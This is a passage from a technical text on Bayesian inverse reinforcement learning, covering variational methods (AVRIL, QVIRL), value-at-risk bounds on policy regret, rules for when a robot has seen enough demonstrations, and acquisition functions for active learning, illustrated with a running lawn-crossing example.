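The first term favours reward functions that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. In the lawn example, q is a single number, the probability of harm. After one crossing, the bound is −1.30 if q stays at 0.5 and −1.17 if q drops to zero. The bound peaks at −0.99 when q is 0.16, which is the exact posterior. When the family does not contain the exact posterior, the method finds only the nearest member.

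The first term still depends on Q-values, and the optimiser needs to know how they change as the rewards change. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), handles this with two neural networks trained together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other outputs a single Q-value for each state and action. For every recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

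log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The expression in the last bracket is the reward that the Q-values imply for that step. The last term links the two networks by pushing q to give this implied reward a high probability density, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning the two together "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function corresponds to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution over reward functions.

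The shortcut loses uncertainty. A true posterior contains many Q-functions, each with its own rewards, and much of its width comes from the differences between them. AVRIL has one Q-function, so each step has one implied reward, and the last term is largest when q is a narrow spike at that value. Only the KL term keeps q wide. With a standard normal prior and an implied reward of zero, the variance that best balances the two terms is exactly 1 − λ, however many demonstrations there are. The width of q therefore depends on λ, which the user chooses, when it should depend on the data.

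Bajgar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in experiments on a nine-square grid. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation in five of the squares fell below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost nothing in eight squares, and lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

AVRIL is still a good imitator. On intensive-care records, where nobody could try out or simulate treatments, it predicted clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods Chan and van der Schaar compared. It also trains in minutes. It is weaker when a user relies on the width of the distribution. In their 2025 work on choosing which demonstrations to request, Bajgar and colleagues found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for that purpose and went back to PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

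### QVIRL

QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's method of computing rewards from Q-values. It learns a distribution over Q-values, instead of a single Q-function, and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

The distribution over Q-values is a joint Gaussian. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation σ and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. The closer the embeddings of two pairs are, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. The covariance of two Q-values is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

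The covariance matters because demonstrations mostly show differences between Q-values. Seeing someone hang out the washing suggests that hanging it out has a higher Q-value than using the dryer, but adding 100 to both values would not change the choice. The uncertainties in the two values are therefore correlated. The Bellman equation also links each action's value to the value of what follows. Suppose that the Q-values of hanging the washing out and of later fetching it in each have a standard deviation of 1, and that fetching it in is certain to be the best action once it is on the line. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for hanging it out is the first Q-value minus 0.9 times the second. This reward has a standard deviation of 1.35 if the two Q-values are independent, but only 0.44 if their correlation is 0.9, because most of the uncertainty cancels.

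In general the best next action is uncertain too, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly Gaussian values with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one is exactly

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν),

where ω is the standard deviation of the difference between them, ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the true maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, compares it with the third action, and so on through the list.

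In the washing-line example, fetching the washing in has a mean value of 8 and leaving it out has a mean of 7.2. If each value has a standard deviation of 1 and they are independent, Clark's formulas give the better of the two a mean of 8.25 and a standard deviation of 0.86. The mean is above 8 because leaving the washing out might be the better choice. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, which uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. Here it would keep the value at 8 and so overestimate the reward for hanging the washing out by about 0.23. They found that this alternative works well in most cases and recommend it as a first version for anyone reimplementing the method.

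With V standing for this approximate value of the next state, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and is therefore Gaussian as well. For a single known next state, its variance is

σ²(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V) + γ²σ²(V).

Computing the likelihood requires a further approximation, because the Boltzmann probability of an action must be averaged over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL divides each gap between two mean Q-values by a number that grows with the uncertainty about the gap, which moves the predicted choice closer to even odds. If the gap is 1.2 and the two Q-values are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of hanging out the washing falls from 77% to 72%.

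Training then minimises the loss

−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(q(R) ‖ prior),

where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions. This resembles the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed, but it is not the same. The bound averages the logarithm of the likelihood, whereas this loss takes the logarithm of the average, which is more forgiving towards reward functions that explain the data badly. In the lawn example, the loss after one crossing would be lowest at a probability of harm of about 0.26, compared with the exact value of 0.16. The method therefore has a built-in tendency to learn too little from each demonstration, in addition to the errors from the Gaussian approximations.

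In a small grid, QVIRL can compute the KL term over all states and actions. In a continuous space, it has to use a sample of points. The sample should include some points that the expert never visited, because the network learns sensible uncertainty only where it has training data. With sampling, the balance between the two terms no longer follows from Bayes' rule, so the user has to set a weight. This brings back a tuning parameter, though one that does not tie the reward to a single Q-function.

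### Checking the calibration

A posterior is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, so its 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on the 100 random eight-by-eight grids described in the previous section. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference for the true posterior. They helped AVRIL by giving it the grid's dynamics and choosing the λ that had brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids.

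| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior (lower is better) | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy (lower is better) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

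AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, so its posterior was badly overconfident. QVIRL's figure was 90%, but a method that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior everywhere would have scored about 90% too, because the true rewards came from the same distribution that QVIRL had as its prior. That method's log density would have been about −2.52, not much worse than ValueWalk's, because the demonstrations left more than half of each grid unvisited and so gave little information about most of the squares.

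The distance from ValueWalk's posterior is a better test of what QVIRL learned. It is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. QVIRL's distance of 0.49 is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 3, and less than a third of AVRIL's. The last row is less favourable to QVIRL, whose predictions of what the expert would do differed from the reference nearly as much as AVRIL's did.

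The methods differed much more in their policies. On the same 0-to-100 scale, planning with the mean reward scored 71 for QVIRL, close to ValueWalk's 75. AVRIL scored −22, worse than acting at random.

### Larger tasks and remaining limits

QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw screen images. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 recorded games each of Pong and Space Invaders, played by a strong AI. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly, and with IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that learns a single Q-function.

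| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, with differences within the statistical error. It also gave higher probabilities to the expert's moves in games it had not seen, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 in Pong against −12.4 for IQ-Learn, and −5.2 against −9.0 in Space Invaders. If these are averages per move, even QVIRL's figures are worse than the −1.8 that guessing evenly among the six available actions would score. QVIRL's good game scores show that it ranks the actions well, but they do not establish that its reward posterior is calibrated, and ValueWalk is too slow to provide a reference for games of this size. The prior also required Bajgar and colleagues to design a measure of similarity between screens and set its weights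 separately for each game.

In smaller environments, the uncertainty estimates were good enough to help choose which demonstrations to request. But the method needs a finite list of actions, because Clark's approximation and the Boltzmann model both require a calculation for each action. A steering angle, for example, would first have to be divided into a set of fixed positions. QVIRL also needs β as an input, and the main experiments used the value that had generated the demonstrations. When Bajgar and colleagues varied β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it.

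The Gaussian shape causes a different problem, in the tails of the distribution. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policy had an average return of 50 in those cases, compared with 62 for the policy based on ValueWalk's samples. On their nine-square grid, many of the true reward posteriors had a longer tail towards low rewards, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce because it is symmetrical. In the lawn example, which is an extreme case, the exact posterior after one crossing assigns a 16% probability to a reward of −8, while a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation assigns about 1% to rewards of −8 or lower.

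## Bounding how badly a policy could do

A robot can use the tail of the posterior to check a policy before acting on it. The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it can't compute the policy's actual regret, but it can compute the regret under every reward function in the posterior. This gives a probability distribution over regret. The mean is the expected regret, but a user worried about rare, severe mistakes needs a value from the upper tail.

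### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two such numbers come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the regret stays within with probability at least α:

VaR = min{z : P(regret ≤ z) ≥ α}.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average regret in the worst 1 − α of cases, such as the worst 5%.

In the lawn example, crossing has a regret of 8 if the lawn is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Going round has a regret of 0 if the lawn is harmful and 2 if it is harmless.

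| Crossings seen | Probability of harm | 0.95-VaR, robot crosses | CVaR of worst 5%, robot crosses | 0.95-VaR and CVaR, robot goes round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 |

After one crossing, crossing again has the lower expected regret (1.29 against 1.68), but going round has the lower VaR. After two, the chance of losing 8 by crossing has dropped to 3.5%. Because this is below 5%, the VaR of crossing falls from 8 to 0. VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond its quantile, so it would be 0 however large that loss was.

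CVaR counts them by averaging regret over the worst 5% of cases. After two crossings, those cases consist of 3.5% with a regret of 8 and 1.5% with a regret of 0, and their average is about 5.7. By this measure the robot should still go round, and crossing becomes the safer choice only after a third crossing. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) worked out CVaR for distributions like this one, where the 5% cutoff can fall partway through a group of cases with the same value, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

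They also point out that CVaR is "coherent", so the combined risk of two tasks never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. VaR can break this rule. Suppose the robot has to cross two unrelated lawns, each with a 3.5% chance of harm. Each crossing has a 0.95-VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one lawn is harmful is 7%, so the VaR for the whole trip is 8. The CVaR for the trip is 8.2, less than twice the 5.7 for a single crossing. A robot that used VaR to check each small task separately could therefore accept a day's work that it would reject as a whole.

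### From posterior samples to a bound

Brown and Niekum turned VaR into a practical test for policies learned from demonstrations. The policy can come from any source, such as a different IRL algorithm or a programmer. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Restrict the candidate reward functions to those whose feature weights have absolute values that add up to one.
2. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that stays within this set.
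3. For each sample, subtract the policy's return from the best possible return to get its regret.
4. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
5. Report the regret at rank k, where k is high enough that this regret is at least the true α-VaR with probability 1 − δ.

The first step fixes the scale of the regrets but removes information about how strongly the person feels. If crossing were the only feature, this step would turn the lawn's +2 and −8 into +1 and −1, so the lawn example keeps its original numbers. The third step adds little computation because PolicyWalk has already found the optimal policy for each sample.

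The obvious choice for k would be αN, for example the 95th of 100 sorted regrets. But that is only an estimate of the VaR, and it will be too low about half the time. To find a safer rank, write ν for the true α-VaR. Each sampled regret falls below ν with probability α. (When many reward functions share the same regret, as in the lawn example, the probability can be smaller, which only makes the bound safer.) The number of samples below ν, call it B, therefore follows a binomial distribution. The regret at rank j, written Yⱼ, is at least ν exactly when no more than j − 1 samples fall below ν, so

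P(ν ≤ Yⱼ) = P(B ≤ j − 1) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to j − 1 and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For large N, B is approximately normal with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). Setting the probability to 1 − δ, with the usual correction of one half for replacing a whole number by a continuous variable, gives

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) + ½, rounded up.

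Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, which is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum's published formula subtracts 1/2 instead of adding it, because their sum runs from 1 to j, so it gives a regret one rank too low. This makes little difference in practice.

In the grid experiments, the chain ran for 10,000 steps. Discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th after that left 495 samples. With the regrets sorted from smallest to largest, the bound on the 0.95-VaR at 95% confidence is the 479th, while the plain estimate is the 471st. The published formula gives the 478th, which provides about 94% confidence. For the 0.99-VaR, the bound is the largest regret in the sample. With fewer than 299 samples, no sampled regret could bound the 0.99-VaR at 95% confidence, because even the largest would be below it more than 5% of the time. The formula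 assumes independent samples, so the real confidence will be lower if the chain moves slowly.

The safety margin can be large when the regret takes only a few values. After two crossings of the lawn, the lawn should be harmful in about 17 or 18 of 495 samples, and 17 such samples are enough to make the regret at rank 479 equal to 8. So the algorithm would report a bound of 8 in more than half of all runs, even though the true VaR is 0. With 5,000 samples it would almost always report 0.

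### Bounds that ignore likelihood

Earlier bounds did not use a posterior. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or colliding with another car. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted number of times each feature occurs. A robot that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations will therefore get the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far, then adds the best policy for that reward function to the collection. It stops when no reward function gives the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm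 never finds the true reward function.

If the feature expectations do not match, the worst reward function puts all its weight on the feature with the biggest mismatch. With normalised weights, the loss is the size of that mismatch. Brown and Niekum use this worst-case feature-count bound as their baseline. It limits the loss relative to the demonstrator, which is the same as regret only if the demonstrator is optimal. On the lawn, a robot that crosses after seeing the owner cross once has matched the owner exactly, so its feature-count bound is 0, even though the Boltzmann model gives a 16% chance of harm. The baseline also can't use partial demonstrations, and it needs enough complete ones to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations accurately.

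Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of demonstrations needed for this. With d features, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of a loss of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, requires

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2d/δ)

demonstrations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function. If the user knows which features are good and which are bad, the resulting policy can be better than the demonstrator's. When the planning is exact, their guarantee replaces the 2d at the front of the formula with 18, so it needs fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features.

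### Results in a grid world

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight types of terrain. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time, and each demonstration was an optimal path of 100 steps. They computed 95% confidence upper bounds on the regret of the policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids in which the bound held |
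|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

"Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports that a Hoeffding-style bound derived from Syed and Schapire's theorem would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the 0.95-VaR bound reaches with one. The paper's stated settings (eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.05) don't produce these figures. They give a bound of 102 from one demonstration and require about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The printed figures fit a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.95, so someone may have entered the confidence level in place of δ.

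The conclusion still holds after the correction. With normalised weights, the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 in reward, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the regret cannot exceed 10. A bound of 102 therefore provides no information, and the Hoeffding-style bound would need more than 100 demonstrations to fall below 10.

The VaR bound gains this efficiency by making more assumptions. It uses the dynamics of the grid, a prior and a model of how the demonstrator chooses, all of which were right or nearly right in this experiment. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same set as the prior, used optimal demonstrators, and set the rationality coefficient β (which they call c) to 100. The 98% success rate shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold.

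Brown and Niekum also tested the method on bad policies, which they made by taking the optimal policy and replacing the action in up to 64 of the 81 squares with a worse one. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds held in more than 95% of the grids. After one demonstration they were much looser, but the feature-count bound was about four times as high as the loosest VaR bound.

### Ranking driving policies

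A bound can also help a user choose between existing policies. In a simulated motorway, Brown and Niekum recorded one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but never left the road or hit another car. They compared three policies. The first avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane, the second stays on the road but ignores other cars, and the third stays on the road and tries to hit them.

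| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so staying on the right produces a larger mismatch with the demonstration than crashing does. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly because it accounts for what else the demonstrator could have done. Someone who keeps steering around traffic probably dislikes collisions, and someone who wanders between lanes probably doesn't care much which lane they are in.

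However, the bound for the policy that ignores other cars is only 0.24 higher than the bound for the policy that never hits one. A user who had set the acceptable regret at 1.1 would have approved both policies.

### What "high confidence" covers

The bound involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The level α describes the robot's uncertainty about the reward function given the demonstrations, and the confidence 1 − δ describes how accurately N samples represent the posterior. More computing time reduces the sampling error, but only more evidence about the person reduces the uncertainty about the reward.

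Features missing from the demonstrations count towards the first kind, as long as the prior leaves them uncertain. The flower bed in the second garden has a 50% chance of being harmful, so a policy that crosses it has a 0.95-VaR of 8, no matter how often the owner has crossed the lawn.

Neither probability accounts for the chance that the prior is wrong. Two careful designers could easily choose different prior probabilities of harm for the robot, such as 0.5 and 0.6. After two crossings, the 0.95-VaR of crossing the lawn would be 0 with the first prior and 8 with the second.

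A wrong likelihood has the same effect. If the robot sets β to 1 when the owner's true value is 0.25, a single crossing lowers the probability of harm to 0.0004, and the 0.95-VaR drops to 0 when it should be 8. Brown and Niekum found this kind of failure in their grids when demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time. With β = 50, the algorithm treated many of the random actions as deliberate, and its bounds were often below the true regret. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was not unusual. The user could not have detected the error from the bound alone, because a β that is too high makes the bound look better.

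Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found that frequent pairs could distort the likelihood. This makes the method more cautious than Bayes' rule. On the lawn, the second crossing would be removed, so the VaR would stay at 8.

A Gaussian approximation of the posterior can also make the bound too low. After two crossings, the exact 0.99-VaR of crossing is 8, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation for the reward gives about 2.7.

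Sampling avoids this error, and the method is four orders of magnitude more data-efficient than earlier bounds, but Niekum's *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics* calls it "computationally intractable". Later work made similar bounds practical for larger tasks by learning from rankings of demonstrations, which needs no planning during sampling.

### When to stop asking for demonstrations

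A robot can use a bound on regret to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), the robot updates its posterior after each demonstration, finds the best policy for the most probable reward function and computes the VaR bound on that policy's regret. If the bound is above a threshold ε, the robot asks for another demonstration. Otherwise, it announces that it has enough.

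A threshold in units of reward would mean little to most users, so Trinh and colleagues divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return).

The best policy scores 0 and a random policy scores 1. A threshold of 0.3 therefore allows the robot to lose at most 30% of what a random policy would lose.

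A drawback of the normalisation is that it makes the two possible mistakes in the lawn example look equally serious. A random policy crosses half the time, so it loses 1 on average if the lawn is harmless and 4 if it is harmful. Going round a harmless lawn therefore has a normalised regret of 2/1 = 2, and crossing a harmful one has a normalised regret of 8/4 = 2. With exact probabilities and α = 0.95, a robot following the rule would ask for a second demonstration after seeing one crossing. After seeing two, it would stop asking and cross the lawn itself, despite the 3.5% chance of harm.

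Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments. A grid and a driving task had a finite set of states, while Lunar Lander and a robot that has to avoid lava had continuous states. They compared the rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets aside every few demonstrations as a test and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. They scored each rule's stopping decisions with the F1 score, which is 1 when a rule never stops too early or too late.

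In the finite environments, the VaR rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Across the experiments, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the unchanged-policy rule's but not significantly different from the held-out test's. The unchanged-policy rule used somewhat fewer demonstrations in the finite environments but was less accurate, since a policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations were alike. With continuous states, the VaR rule needed the fewest demonstrations.

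The dangerous mistake is to stop too early. When Trinh and colleagues added suboptimal demonstrations, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and more often after that. Repeated checking adds a smaller risk because the 5% allowance for sampling error applies to each check, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has several chances to stop early by luck.

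They also ran a study in which 11 people gave demonstrations in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3.

| | VaR rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating of the final policy out of 5, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
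| Rating of the final policy out of 5, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Participants gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the grid and 8% in the driving task, even though they had written the driving reward functions themselves. The VaR rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations with participants than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suggest this was because people choose informative situations to demonstrate, whereas the simulated demonstrators chose states at random.

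Trinh and colleagues offer a second rule for users who already have an acceptable policy. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when its new policy is very likely to beat the old one by a chosen percentage. In the finite environments, the rule's F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.95 when it was 60%, mostly because the robot kept asking when it already had enough demonstrations. The rule divides by the old policy's return, so that return must be above zero. In the lawn example, the natural baseline is to go round, which has a return of exactly 0, so the percentage is undefined.

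Bajgar and colleagues use nearly the same stopping criterion, which they call "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A policy is PAC if the posterior probability that its regret is ε or more is at most δ, which here corresponds to 1 − α. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to meet this criterion when the robot knows β and chooses which states to ask about. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, β = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about two trillion. But in their experiments on a 100-square grid with two starting squares and β = 4, the best version of their method met the criterion for the same ε and δ within 50 queries.

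*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes asking for a demonstration in the state where the VaR bound on regret is highest. When Trinh and colleagues added this method to their stopping rule in the two finite environments, the robot needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer states, with no loss of accuracy.

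## Choosing which question to ask the human

A robot that has not yet seen enough demonstrations can choose which one to ask for next. Active IRL does this in a loop.

1. Compute the posterior over reward functions from the demonstrations so far.
2. Score each possible query with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful the answer would be.
3. Put the query with the highest score to the person.
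4. Add the answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

A query usually specifies a state, and the person answers with the action they would take there or a whole trajectory starting there. In a task like driving, it can be more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. Most of the computing time goes into the posterior (step 1), which took between five seconds and five minutes per query in the 2025 grid experiments by Bajgar and colleagues. Step 2 took less than 0.03 seconds.

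### Learning the reward or improving the policy

Which question is most useful depends on the aim. A biologist who applies IRL to mice in a maze wants to know the reward function, so the best question is the one that most reduces uncertainty about it. A robot has to act, so it needs a good apprentice policy, and some of its uncertainty about the reward may not affect what it should do.

Suppose the robot in the lawn example has seen the owner cross once, so the probability of harm is 0.16. It also has two other errands, one of which is to a shed that it can reach by a paved shortcut or by a longer route worth 0. The robot knows the shortcut is harmless, but the time saved could be worth either 2 or 14 to the owner, with equal probability. The other errand is to the far side of a pond, and the robot knows the left and right paths are equally good. The table shows what the robot would gain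 at each place from one more demonstration (with β = 0.25) and from an error-free answer to a direct question.

| Place | Information from a demonstration | Information from an error-free answer | Return gained from a demonstration | Return gained from an error-free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.11 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Paved shortcut | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Paths round the pond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

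The information columns give the expected information gain, which is the entropy (uncertainty) of the current distribution minus its average entropy after the answer. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For the lawn, the entropy is now 0.64 bits. It would fall to 0.22 if the owner crossed again and rise to 0.89 if the owner went round, for a probability-weighted average of 0.53. A demonstration therefore removes only 0.11 bits on average. The gain is small because an owner this unreliable might take either route whatever the state of the lawn.

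Given the biologist's aim, the better question is about the shortcut. The answer wouldn't help the robot, though, because it should take the shortcut whether the reward is 2 or 14. Another demonstration at the lawn could change the robot's route, because it would go round if the owner did. This possibility raises its expected return from 0.39 to 0.89.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, use this increase in return as an acquisition function, which they call expected myopic gain:

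gain(q) = Σ P(o) × [V(best policy after o) − V(current policy)].

The sum runs over the possible answers o to query q, and both values are averages over the posterior after o. No other rule does better on average for a single query. "Myopic" means the rule treats each query as the last. After two crossings, one more demonstration has zero gain, because even a detour would leave the probability of harm at 0.08, below the 0.2 at which the robot changes its route. But three detours in a row would raise the probability to 0.32, which is enough to change the route.

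Expected myopic gain takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out a new posterior and policy for every possible answer to every possible query. Most other acquisition functions are substitutes for it that take less computation.

### Uncertainty about the person's policy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that uncertainty about the reward does not always matter. In a state with only one available action, for example, every reward function leads to the same behaviour. They therefore measured uncertainty about the person's policy instead.

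Each reward function in the posterior implies a probability that the person takes action a in state s. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K bins and write μ(a, k) for the posterior probability that this value falls in bin k. The score of a state, its policy entropy, is

H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ Σ μ(a, k) log μ(a, k),

where |A| is the number of actions and the sums run over actions and bins.

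The paths round the pond correctly score zero, because the robot is certain that the owner takes each path half the time. But the owner takes the shortcut with probability 0.62 if the reward is 2 and 0.97 if it is 14. With ten bins, the shortcut scores 1 bit and the lawn 0.64, so the robot would ask about the shortcut even though it already knows what to do there.

Bajgar and colleagues make the same objection with an example in which the best action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1. Their example does not quite show the problem with the original rule, because at their β of 2 the person takes the best action more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. With ten bins, both probabilities fall in the same bin and the score is zero. The problem does appear when the person is less reliable.

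Policy entropy also does not account for how bad a mistake would be or how soon the robot will reach the state. Cohn and colleagues compared it with expected myopic gain on a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.2, which makes only the squares near the start matter, policy entropy did about as well as random queries. Expected myopic gain did clearly better at 0.2, and also at 0.9 and 0.999. But at 0.99 policy entropy did better by the fourth and fifth queries, so choosing the best single query each time did not produce the best series.

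### The state with the highest risk

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the policy the robot would actually follow, which in their method is the best policy π for the most probable reward function. The score of a state is the VaR (the quantile defined in the previous section) of the regret from that state onwards:

score(s) = VaR[V*(s) − V^π(s)].

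Here V* is the return of the best policy for each sampled reward function, and V^π is the return of the robot's policy. After one crossing, the lawn has a 0.95-VaR of 8, while the shortcut and the pond each have a 0.95-VaR of 0, so the robot asks about the lawn. It stops asking when no state has a VaR above a chosen threshold.

In one grid, the robot had to cross blue terrain from every square on the right-hand side. When it chose questions by policy entropy, it asked about that side twice. With VaR, it asked there once and then asked about a yellow area that it could avoid, since knowing more about unavoidable terrain would not improve its route.

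The weakness of this rule is that the regret from a state includes mistakes the robot makes later. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two choices in a row. The first is between actions worth +2 and −2, and the second is between actions worth +10 and −10. The robot doesn't know which action is which in either choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 0.9-VaR is 22 from the first choice and 20 from the second, so the robot asks about the first. If the task is equally likely to start at either choice, a reliable answer about the first lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one about the second would have lowered it to 1.

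The VaR method works well in practice, and Bajgar and colleagues themselves call it a strong option. It also works with other kinds of question. Brown and colleagues had the robot show a trajectory starting from the riskiest state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. An earlier method based on information gain needed fewer of these questions, but it took 866 seconds to choose each one, while VaR took 0.01 seconds.

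### Action entropy and the jail state

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, designed an acquisition function for whole trajectories. It adds up the entropy of the person's predicted action at each step:

score(s₀) = E[Σ H(p(a | sₜ))].

The sum runs over the states sₜ of a trajectory that starts at s₀, p(a | sₜ) is the probability of action a in state sₜ, averaged over the posterior, and E is the average over predicted trajectories.

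An action can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know the reward or because the person chooses partly at random. At the lawn, the next action has an entropy of 0.995 bits, of which 0.887 would remain even if the robot knew the reward. At the pond, the entropy is exactly 1 bit, and all of it comes from the person's random choice. A robot that asks where entropy is highest would therefore choose the pond over the lawn, and would choose it again afterwards because the answer taught it nothing.

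Bajgar and colleagues built a grid in which this happens from the start. One corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave. All five actions there have the same result, so the person picks among them at random, which gives the jail the highest possible action entropy at every step. A robot using the rule asks for a demonstration from the jail, sees the person stay there, and keeps asking for the same demonstration forever. On the same grid, the two rules they propose found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs. The action-entropy rule also stalled on ordinary random grids after about 50 queries, because it kept selecting states in which several actions were about equally good.

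### Information about rewards and about mistakes

The remedy is to subtract the randomness that would remain if the reward were known. The result is the expected information gain about the reward, which Bajgar and colleagues call Reward-EIG. For a demonstration τ starting from state s₀,

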